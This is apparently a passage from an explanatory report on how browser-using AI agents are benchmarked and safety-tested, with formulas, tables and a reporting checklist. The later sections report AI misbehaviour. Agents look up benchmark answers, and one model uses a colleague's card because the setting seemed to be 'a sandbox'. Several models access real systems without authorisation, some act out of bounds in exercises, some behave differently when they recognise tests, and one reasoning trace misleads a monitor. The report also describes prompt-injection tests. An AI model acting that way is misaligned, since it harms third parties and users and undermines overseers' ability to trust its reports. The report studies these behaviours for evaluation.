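That leaves about 8 points unexplained. Operator may have lost them because it had to finish on a particular website, because the reviewers were stricter, or because the product had changed. OpenAI's exclusions may also have raised the 87%. Location may also have contributed, but testing that would require running the same tasks from two places with the same judges.

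### A search agent as a baseline

A score is easier to interpret when readers know how well a very simple system does on the same tasks. Xue and colleagues built one that writes a Google query, opens one of the results and checks whether the answer is there. It never clicks a filter or fills in a form. People judged its runs on 100 tasks from each of two benchmarks.

A simple search agent built by Xue and colleagues solved 51% of the tasks in WebVoyager. The benchmark's own agent had scored 57% with images, which looks much less impressive by comparison. Xue and colleagues think the tasks are easy partly because a language model generated most of them from a set of examples.

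On Online-Mind2Web, the search agent solved 22% of the tasks. It solved nearly half of the easy tasks, which a person can finish in five steps or fewer, but only 18% of the medium tasks and 3% of the hard ones, which take at least eleven steps. With 100 tasks per benchmark, each overall score has a margin of error of 8 to 10 points, which is far too small to explain the gap between the benchmarks' scores.

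Operator scored 87% on WebVoyager but 61% on Online-Mind2Web, a drop of 26 points. The search agent's score fell by a similar amount, from 51% to 22%, so Operator's lead over simple searching hardly changed (36 points on WebVoyager and 39 on Online-Mind2Web). This suggests that much of the difference between Operator's two scores is due to WebVoyager's easier tasks, though the comparison is rough because Operator wasn't supposed to use Google on Online-Mind2Web.

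In the same 2025 tests by Xue and colleagues, only two of the five newer agents, Operator and Claude Computer Use 3.7, beat SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024. This is another reason to doubt that agents had improved as much as WebVoyager scores suggested.

### Running many models in the same harness

The software around a model affects its score too. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, divide this software into a scaffold, which supplies the prompts and tools that turn a model into an agent, and a common system that assigns the tasks and records the runs. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks, completing 21,730 runs at a cost of about $40,000. On Online-Mind2Web they used two scaffolds, Browser Use and SeeAct.

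Earlier work had tested at least four of these models with the same scaffold on only two of the nine benchmarks. Anyone comparing scores from the models' separate announcements would usually have been comparing scaffolds as well as models.

Using a shared evaluation system doesn't remove every difference between runs. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace the model behind an unchanged name without notice, so two runs a month apart under the same name may use different models. They also found that scaffolds can fail silently, which makes a model look worse than it is.

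Researchers who used a language model to help read agents' logs found that some agents had looked up the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, to get the answers. AssistantBench's instructions not to guess lowered some scores, because Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes withheld an answer it had found.

The project's *AssistantBench Leaderboard* also shows that a ranking may rest on little evidence. It covers 33 tasks, and the top two models have one run each. OpenAI's o3 scored 38.8% and GPT-5 scored 35.2%, a difference of about one task. The difference in cost, $15 for o3 and $42 for GPT-5, is easier to trust.

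A shared harness may also suit one model better than another. In an extreme example from outside the browser, Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% on a set of interactive puzzles in a neutral harness and 99.9% in OpenAI's own. The neutral score is better for comparing models, while the higher score is closer to what a customer using OpenAI's software would get.

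### Where browser benchmarks stand in late 2026

All the WebVoyager and Operator results above are now out of date. *OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, June 2026) reports 67.0% on Online-Mind2Web for an open model with only 4 billion parameters, above Operator's 61%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports 92.8% for GPT-5.4, compared with 70.9% for the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser.

In December, *Introducing MolmoWeb 2* (Wiggers, 2026) announced a family of open web agents from the research institute Ai2. Le Fil IA's *MolmoWeb 2* (2026) summarises their scores. Office work in a browser is close to solved. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) tested models on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, using only screenshots as input.

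| Benchmark | Model | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Office tasks | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra, Claude Opus 5.5 | 98 |
| WebVoyager | GLM-5.3-Flash | 95.4 |
| WebVoyager | MolmoWeb 2 27B | 94.2 |
| Online-Mind2Web | GPT-5.4 | 92.8 |
| Online-Mind2Web | MolmoWeb 2 27B | 75.3 |
| Online-Mind2Web | Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.8 |
| Odysseys | MolmoWeb 2 27B | 46.0 |
| WebRetriever | Kimi K3 | 28 |

Near the top of the scale, rankings depend on very few tasks. The two WebVoyager scores differ by about eight tasks in 643. In the office test, most of the points that the four best models lost came from two tasks about following a drawn line, and each model scored at least 99.5% on the other 50. Artificial Analysis tried to write harder tasks that were still fair, but none separated the best models by browser skill. It says the strongest models have also nearly saturated other public browser benchmarks.

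Agents still have room to improve on harder live benchmarks. One of these, Odysseys, has 200 long tasks that span several websites. Another, WebRetriever, covers 800 sites. *WebFovea* lists human-checked WebRetriever scores of 28% for Kimi K3 and about 10% for two agents built on the much older GPT-4o. These scores don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do on WebRetriever.

The table's Online-Mind2Web scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and MolmoWeb come from an evaluation with GPT-6 Luna as the judge, while the GPT-5.4 score comes from OpenAI's own test. The 27-point gap between GPT-5.4 and Opus therefore also does not show that GPT-5.4 is 27 points better. *BrowserForge* (2026), which scores its agents with a small version of WebJudge, lists the proprietary systems in its table "for reference only".

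Even a single report may use different judges for different benchmarks. The *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (September 2026) uses GPT-4o to judge WebVoyager and a Gemini model to judge Odysseys, because each benchmark's official method requires it. Keeping an old judge makes new scores easier to compare with old ones, but it also preserves that judge's errors.

High live scores may also drop under stricter checking. *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026) tested models on an offline version of WebVoyager that keeps all 643 tasks and checks the site's database as well as the pages visited. Five models scored 12.8 to 33.1 points lower than in their developers' live results. Part of the gap arose because live judges accepted runs that left the cart empty or the booking unsubmitted. But the environment changed along with the judging, so the share of the gap due to each can't be determined, as with Operator's.

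### Comparing two agents fairly

To find out which of two agents is better, an evaluator should test both on the same tasks, with the same judge, and from the same city and type of network. The evaluator should also run their attempts at each task close together and in random order. If an outage spoils one attempt, the evaluator should repeat both, because if only the spoiled one is repeated, the other agent will have faced an older version of the page.

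Some commercial agents run in a browser on their maker's servers, where the evaluator can't choose the network. The test then compares two products, including their networks, and the report should say so. To find out which model is better, the evaluator has to run both in the same harness.

The number of attempts per task must also match. Ai2 (2026) reported in April that, on two benchmarks, the first MolmoWeb with four parallel attempts at each task beat the best single-attempt score among all the models Ai2 had evaluated. Extra attempts help any agent whose results vary between attempts. Suppose an agent always solves 60 of 100 tasks, solves another 20 half the time and never solves the rest. It averages 70% with one attempt but solves about 79% of the tasks at least once in four attempts. A user benefits only if something picks out the successful attempt.

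Once both agents have attempted every task, the evaluator can compare them task by task. Suppose agent A solves 180 of 300 tasks (60%) and agent B solves 165 (55%):

| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 150 | 30 |
| A fails | 15 | 105 |

The 255 tasks on which the agents agree don't affect the difference between them. Only the other 45 do. If b is the number of tasks that only A solves, c the number that only B solves, and n the total, then

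difference = (b − c) ÷ n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) ÷ n

Here the difference is 15 ÷ 300, or 5 points, and the standard error is 2.2 points. The margin of error is about twice that, or 4.3 points, so A is probably better. If the evaluator had treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of tasks, the margin would have been 7.9 points, and the same difference would have looked like chance. Comparing the agents task by task narrows the margin because a hard task is usually hard for both.

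Repeated runs narrow the margin further, up to a point. The variance of the measured difference is

(T + R/k) ÷ n

where T is the variation between tasks in how much better one agent really is, R is the random variation between runs, and k is the number of runs per agent. If two-thirds of the variation in the example is random, three runs of each agent reduce the margin from 4.3 to 3.2 points. Unlimited runs would reduce it only to 2.5, because the evaluator would still have just 300 tasks.

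These formulas assume that tasks succeed or fail independently, but tasks on the same website often fail together. WebVoyager has about 43 tasks per site, so if one site starts blocking an agent, that agent's score can drop by almost 7 points. An evaluator can allow for this by repeatedly drawing whole websites at random with replacement, recalculating the difference each time, and seeing how much it varies. With only 15 sites, the resulting margin is uncertain, so results by site are worth publishing too.

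### A reporting checklist

A published result should include enough detail for another team to repeat the run and recompute the score. The table below lists what to report and checks a 2026 result against that list, the 68.6% that Akkil and colleagues measured for Operator. They also wrote guidelines for such reports, so their paper should include more of these details than most.

| What to report | Operator on Emergence WebVoyager |
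|---|---|
| Agent, model version and harness | Names the product but gives no version |
| Tasks, with every removal and edit | 535 tasks, publicly available, with dates filled in by a script |
| City, network, language and account | Recommends an American address but doesn't say where this run took place |
| Dates of the run | Not given, though an example task has dates in May 2025 |
| Rule for refusals, and how many occurred | Gives the rule but no count of CAPTCHAs or human help |
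| Attempts per task | Allows retries only for outside causes, and doesn't say how many there were |
| Judge, and how reliable it is | Two researchers per task, who agreed 95.9% of the time |
| Overall score with a margin of error | 68.6%, no margin |
| Results by site and by task | By site only |
| Time and cost | 29 to 1,370 seconds per task, no cost |
| Screenshots or videos of the runs | Tells evaluators to record videos, but doesn't say whether Operator's are public |
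| Check for leaked answers | Not mentioned |

The paper describes its tasks and judging well, so a reader can tell what Operator had to do and who decided whether it succeeded. It describes the observer much less well, even though it criticises other studies for leaving out the location.

Readers can calculate the missing margins of error themselves. With 535 tasks, the overall score has a margin of about 4 points either way, or more if tasks on the same site tend to fail together. The results by site are much less certain. Operator succeeded on 35% of the Booking.com tasks, but with only 35 tasks, the margin is about 16 points. Even with that margin, the score is far below the 100% Operator reached on Apple's site. Without the dates and location of the test, though, nobody can tell whether Booking.com was hard for Operator in general or only for a visitor from that place at that time.

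## Safety evaluations of web agents

A safety test of a web agent counts how often the agent does something harmful, such as buying an item nobody asked for, sending private data to a stranger or obeying instructions that an outsider planted in a page (prompt injection). Because the agent can do these things only on pages it reaches, the measured rate applies only to the pages that sites served it during the test. A visitor who gets different pages may face a different risk.

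### How refusals lower the rate of unsafe acts

Suppose an evaluator gives an agent 100 tasks, each on a different live page. Sites block the agent on 21 of them, the share that Chen and colleagues measured for visitors identifying themselves as ChatGPT-User. On the remaining 79 pages, the agent commits 8 unsafe acts.

unsafe acts per attempt = 8 ÷ 100 = 8%

unsafe acts per page reached = 8 ÷ 79 ≈ 10%

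The 8% estimates how often a user with this agent on this network would experience harm, while the 10% is how often harm occurs once a site lets the agent in. If sites later stopped refusing the agent, harm per attempt could rise from 8% to 10% without any change in the agent.

Site refusals also distort comparisons between agents. A second agent that acts unsafely at the same rate on the pages it reaches, but gets past all the refusals, would commit about 10 unsafe acts in 100 attempts. The first agent would look safer per attempt only because sites blocked it more often.

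Neither figure shows what the agent would have done on the 21 pages it never saw. The rate for all 100 pages would be 8% if it had behaved safely on all 21, and 29% if it had misbehaved on all 21. Using 10% for all 100 pages assumes that the missing pages were about as risky as the others. They may well be riskier, because shops and travel sites refuse agents more often than most sites do, and an agent can spend money there.

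### A page version that one observer never gets

Suppose a site serves a dangerous version of a page, such as one with a planted instruction, to 5% of visitors. It chooses the version based on a stable trait, such as the visitor's network or browser, so each visitor always gets the same version.

An evaluator who runs the agent 300 times as one observer has a 95% chance of never seeing the dangerous version. If all 300 runs are clean, the true rate of unsafe acts for that observer is probably below 1%, but the runs reveal nothing about the other version. With m independently chosen observers, the chance that all of them miss it is

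(1 − 0.05)^m

If a site shows a dangerous version to 5% of observers, the chance that 60 independently chosen observers all miss it is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. Sixty visits from different observers are far more likely to find that version than 300 runs from one observer. For a version that reaches only 1% of observers, the evaluator would need about 300 observers for the same assurance.

Observers have to differ in whatever determines which version the site serves. If that is the network, sixty browser profiles in one data centre count as a single observer. Ten profiles on each of six networks count as six observers, and would still miss the dangerous version 74% of the time. If the site instead serves a random version on every visit, 300 runs from one place would almost certainly find the dangerous one. An evaluator usually doesn't know which rule a site follows, so it is safer to vary the observer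 and also repeat some visits.

An unsafe agent may still behave safely when it receives the dangerous version of a page. If 5% of observers receive that version and the agent misbehaves on it one time in five, a single run by a random observer has a 1% chance of showing the problem. Sixty such runs would miss it 55% of the time. Using many observers to find and save the different versions of a page, then running the agent many times on a copy of each, is more efficient.

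### Safety rules on replicas

Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *ST-WebAgentBench*, avoid both problems by running every task on replicas. Their 375 tasks use WebArena's code-hosting site and shop-management system, plus SuiteCRM, an open-source program for customer records. The tasks carry a total of 3,057 rules of six kinds:

| Kind of rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Consent | Ask before deleting a customer's record |
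| Boundaries | A sales assistant may not open financial reports |
| Strict execution | Don't invent a bank account when filing expenses |
| Hierarchy | Keep new code repositories private, even if the user asks for a public one |
| Robustness | Ignore instructions hidden in a "Job Title" field |
| Error handling | When a maintenance notice appears, report it and stop |

Their main score counts a task only if the agent finished it without breaking any rule:

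completion under policy = tasks completed with no violation ÷ all tasks

Three agents completed 24.3% of the tasks on average, but only 15.0% without breaking a rule, so about 38% of the completed tasks involved at least one violation. The rate of completion without violations fell from 18.2% on tasks with one rule to 7.1% on tasks with five or more. The agents ran on GPT-4o, so these results are weak evidence about current systems.

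An agent that does nothing scores zero on this measure, which stops excessive caution from passing as safety. Levy and colleagues also report a risk ratio, which divides the violations of each kind by the number of rules of that kind. An agent that gets stuck on the first page has a low risk ratio because it has little chance to break the rules about later pages, a problem similar to the one refusals cause. Counting only the runs in which the agent reached a point where it could break the rule would correct this.

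Like other replicas, these applications show every agent the same pages but contain only the dangers the test's designers built into them. Levy and colleagues had fewer rules about boundaries, robustness and errors because each such rule needed its own specially prepared page.

### What system cards disclose

Developers publish many of their safety results in system cards, documents that describe how they tested a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes a test of computer and browser tasks in workplace applications such as email, messaging and sales software. The tasks had ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, but each had a safe way to finish. OpenAI tested each model with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when to pause and ask the user.

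| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol (%) | GPT-5.6 Sol with policy (%) | GPT-6 Astra (%) | GPT-6 Astra with policy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1 | 8.8 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

The policy cut the older model's overall rate by more than half, so a safety score depends on the instructions as well as the model. The rate for unauthorised transactions is higher than the overall rate in three of the four columns. This is possible only if OpenAI calculated the transaction rate on a smaller set of tasks, presumably those where a transaction could happen. That is a sensible choice, but readers need the number of tasks in each set to work out how certain the rates are.

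OpenAI doesn't state in the card whether these applications were live or replicas, where the agent's browser was, what the accounts contained or when the runs took place. The applications were probably replicas, because OpenAI controlled their permissions and filled them with similar-looking items. If so, OpenAI could confirm it in one sentence, and readers wouldn't need to know the browser's location.

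The card omits the same four details for its prompt-injection tests. In OpenAI's own test, the share of planted instructions that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. At the higher rate, an agent that met 100 independent attacks would have about a 19% chance of obeying at least one. Gray Swan, an outside testing company, used 1,810 attacks collected earlier in 2026. It estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in 8.5% of scenarios against Astra, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

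Both tests measure these rates on pages that already contain an attack. A user's risk also depends on how often sites serve such pages to that user's agent, which neither test measures. Text written only for agents seems to be rare on popular sites, although Chen and colleagues cite reports from 2026 of decoy pages and a defamatory biography served only to AI systems.

OpenAI discloses more about another browsing test, in which the agent had no internet connection but could reach a simulated message board. Planted posts on the board urged it to do things like reveal private information. GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra each found the board in at least 97.5% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the posts' instructions 52% of the time, and Astra never did. Astra's result therefore can't be explained by a failure to find the board.

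Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes agent tests in coding and computer-use settings, which Anthropic ran without the additional safeguards it applies in production. Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison, and matched or beat its predecessor on every prompt-injection test. Because the tests left out those safeguards, the results reflect the model more than the product customers use.

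Anthropic also reports separate injection tests for browser use and computer use, and a "Live bug bounty across surfaces". "Live" may mean people attacked the agent in real time, so the title alone isn't evidence that the agent visited public websites. Both companies have since released newer models, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the results here are no longer their latest.

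### Why harmful tasks seldom run live

On a live site, an unsafe act can hurt someone who never agreed to take part in a test. An evaluator can reset a replica after an agent deletes a customer's record or emails a stranger, but a real customer's data may be lost permanently. Testing prompt injection live is also risky because other people's agents may read a hostile instruction that the evaluator posts on a public page.

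Blocking the last step of a task gives only limited protection in a safety test. ClawBench can stop a purchase because a person has already identified the request that completes it. But safety tests are meant to reveal acts that nobody planned, so nobody can list all the requests to block. In WebSP-Eval, for example, a model deactivated a Pinterest account when the task was only to sign out.

The requests an agent sends before the last step also reach the site. The agent might hold the last table at a restaurant for ten minutes while it fills in the booking form, or send a seller a question that takes half an hour to answer. One run does little damage, but a benchmark may repeat it thousands of times.

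When collecting training data on live sites, *Fara-7B* never let its agents pass a critical point, such as making a purchase, without a user's approval. This protects other people, but the data has no examples of what happens after a critical point, and the paper warns that the model may behave unexpectedly there. A live test with the same rule can show whether an agent stops before paying, but not whether it would pay the right amount to the right seller once the user agreed.

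### When an agent recognises a test

Replicas prevent this harm but may look fake. A model that detects it is in a test may behave differently than it would in real use. It might be more careful because the test appears to be graded, or more reckless because its actions appear to have no real consequences.

Direct measurements for agents that use a browser are scarce. The closest come from Anthropic's training data. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined a group of training tasks on mock websites and applications. It counted the runs in which a model did something reckless, dishonest or risky and justified it by noting that the setting was simulated:

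| Model and stage of training | Share of runs (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5, early | 0.65 |
| Claude Mythos 5, late | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 5, late | 0.21 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, late | 0.022 |

In one run, Mythos 5 needed to buy a ticket but had no card of its own. It noted that using a colleague's card without permission might be misuse, then used the card because this was "a sandbox anyway". The website was in fact fake. The counts in the table leave out runs in which a model recognised that the setting was fake and behaved well, so models probably recognised this more often than the table shows.

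In a 2026 study, OpenAI had Astra continue 54,218 past tasks from its employees' coding sessions, with a language model imitating the tools' responses. Astra's written reasoning showed that it suspected a test in 9.6% of these runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. The tasks were real, but suspicion was more common when the tool responses were simulated.

Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, found much higher rates. Across its six test environments, Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning-effort setting and 50.6% at the highest. Partly for this reason, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. All these figures count only what a model writes in its reasoning, so they may miss unexpressed awareness.

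An agent is less likely to recognize a replica site as a test if the site has ordinary clutter, realistic names and a history of past activity. It also helps to search the web for traces of earlier test runs, because an agent with internet access could find them. Since none of this is certain to work, evaluators should report the rate of unsafe acts separately for runs in which the agent mentions a test and runs in which it doesn't.

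### Tests that reached real systems

Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real system as part of a test. Anthropic's September assessment covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security exercises. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The incidents involved seven runs and four models, all in exercises built by the same outside partner. A replica used to test web agents relies on the same kind of isolation, although these incidents didn't involve ordinary browsing.

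Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) first disclosed three incidents in July. The company then regarded them as closer to operational failures, since the models' reasoning often described the internet as simulated. It later concluded that it had relied too much on what the models wrote, and that the models had evidence the network was real but interpreted it in ways that let them continue.

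The models differed in what made them stop. Mythos 5 kept going when Anthropic replayed parts of its run with stronger signs that the systems were real, and stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had correctly recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. Anthropic replayed that run with different pieces of added information:

| Information added | Runs that acted on the real system (%) |
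|---|---|
| None | 69 |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 67 |
| A notice on the system that access wasn't permitted | 23 |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0 |

Knowing that the target was off limits had a large effect on Opus 4.7's behavior, but knowing that it was real had none. A safety test's prompt should therefore state which systems the agent may use, rather than rely on calling the setting a simulation.

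In one incident, one of Anthropic's monitors, a language model that reviews runs afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, but about 50% when the reasoning was removed. The model had repeatedly stated in its reasoning that everything was simulated, which apparently persuaded the monitor as well. In another incident, though, the monitor would probably have missed the harm if the model hadn't described it in its reasoning. An evaluator should therefore have a judge assess the actions alone first, then use the reasoning to look for anything the first pass missed.

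Anthropic tried to reproduce the behaviour in a simulation, with 150 runs of an exercise that had no permitted solution. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In every harmful run, the model treated at least part of the setting as fake, this time correctly, so Anthropic is cautious about what the results predict for real systems. It also expects the rates to be higher than in a fixed test, because the software running the simulation actively tried to provoke bad behaviour.

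A test can cause harm even without an isolation error. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a security test, and the model took unauthorised actions on the live internet.

### Are controlled tests enough to compare models?

There is a good argument that all this matters only for estimating real-world risk, not for choosing between two models in the same harness. On a replica, both models get the same pages and no site refuses either of them, so any difference beyond chance must come from the models. This is the reason to run harmful tasks on replicas. OpenAI's coding simulation gives the argument some support. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 57% fewer after OpenAI excluded the tasks on which either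 model mentioned a test.

A ranking of models from one controlled test may not hold in another. OpenAI gave models very hard security exercises next to a tempting system that was out of bounds. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra carried out out-of-bounds attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated exercises, where language models imitated every response.

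The wording of the instructions also affected the results of AISI's test. According to OpenAI's card, Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, but in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. A comparison that uses only one wording could miss a large difference that appears under the other.

Models that recognise tests at different rates can also get different scores for the same conduct. Suppose two models each act unsafely in 10% of runs when they take the setting for real and in 2% when they recognise a test. If the first recognises half of its tests and the second a tenth, their measured rates will be

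first model: 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10% = 6%

second model: 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 10% = 9.2%

The first looks about a third safer, although a user would see no difference. Running more tasks on the same replica wouldn't fix this.

Finally, sites may treat two products differently, which affects how often each one acts unsafely. An agent that reaches 95% of the pages it tries, and acts unsafely on 4% of those it reaches, acts unsafely in 3.8% of attempts. An agent with a higher unsafe rate of 5% that reaches only 70% of pages does so in 3.5% of attempts. A controlled test can rank the models' behaviour on its own pages, but ranking the products' effects on users also requires live data on which pages they reach.

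### A combined procedure

An evaluator can keep harmful actions on replicas and use the live web only to find out what pages agents receive:

1. **Define the unsafe acts** before any run, and note which pages make each one possible.
2. **Survey the live pages** from several observers, using scripts that only load and save pages and never log in or submit a form. Vary the city, type of network, browser and language, and include the agent's own software and identification. Visit twice as each observer to measure noise, and return a few days later to any page that differed, as Chen and colleagues did.
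3. **Build replicas** of the usual version and of each unusual one that matters. Add planted dangers there, where no outsider can come across them.
4. **Check the isolation** from inside the agent's own browser by trying to open an outside page. State in the prompt which systems are in scope, and have software stop the run if the agent reaches anything else.
5. **Run the agent** many times on each version, and reset the replica between runs. Vary the wording of the instructions, and include some tasks that have no permitted solution, a condition Anthropic's earlier tests had not covered in combination with mixed signs of realism.
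6. **Send the agent to live sites** for a small set of tasks that only involve reading, with a fresh, logged-out browser. Block requests that submit data, and record each refusal.
7. **Report** the attempts, refusals, pages reached, runs that reached a danger and unsafe acts as separate counts.

Evaluators can't see pages behind a login or a checkout on read-only visits, so replicas of those pages depend on what the evaluator can see with a test account. Software like WAREX, which alters pages on their way from the site to the agent, is a partial alternative to replicas. It can add a harmless test message to a live page so that only the test agent sees the message, provided that the evaluator blocks every request the agent might send in response.

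Suppose the survey finds an unusual version of a page for 3 of 60 observers. On the replicas, the agent acts unsafely in 4 of 200 runs on the usual version (2%) and in 60 of 200 on the unusual one (30%). The expected rate per page reached is

0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30% = 3.4%

If sites refuse the agent 21% of the time, the expected rate of unsafe acts is 0.79 × 3.4%, or about 2.7% of attempts. Nearly half of these expected acts come from a version of the site that an evaluator testing as a single observer would probably never have seen.

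The 5% is the least certain number because it comes from only three of 60 observers. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 14%, which would put the rate per page reached between 2.3% and 5.9%. The calculation also assumes that the 60 observers are a fair sample of the agent's users. If the evaluator instead chose them to be as different from one another as possible, the survey is better for finding unusual versions, but the evaluator can't use it to estimate how many users receive them. In that case, the evaluator should report the 2% and 30% separately.
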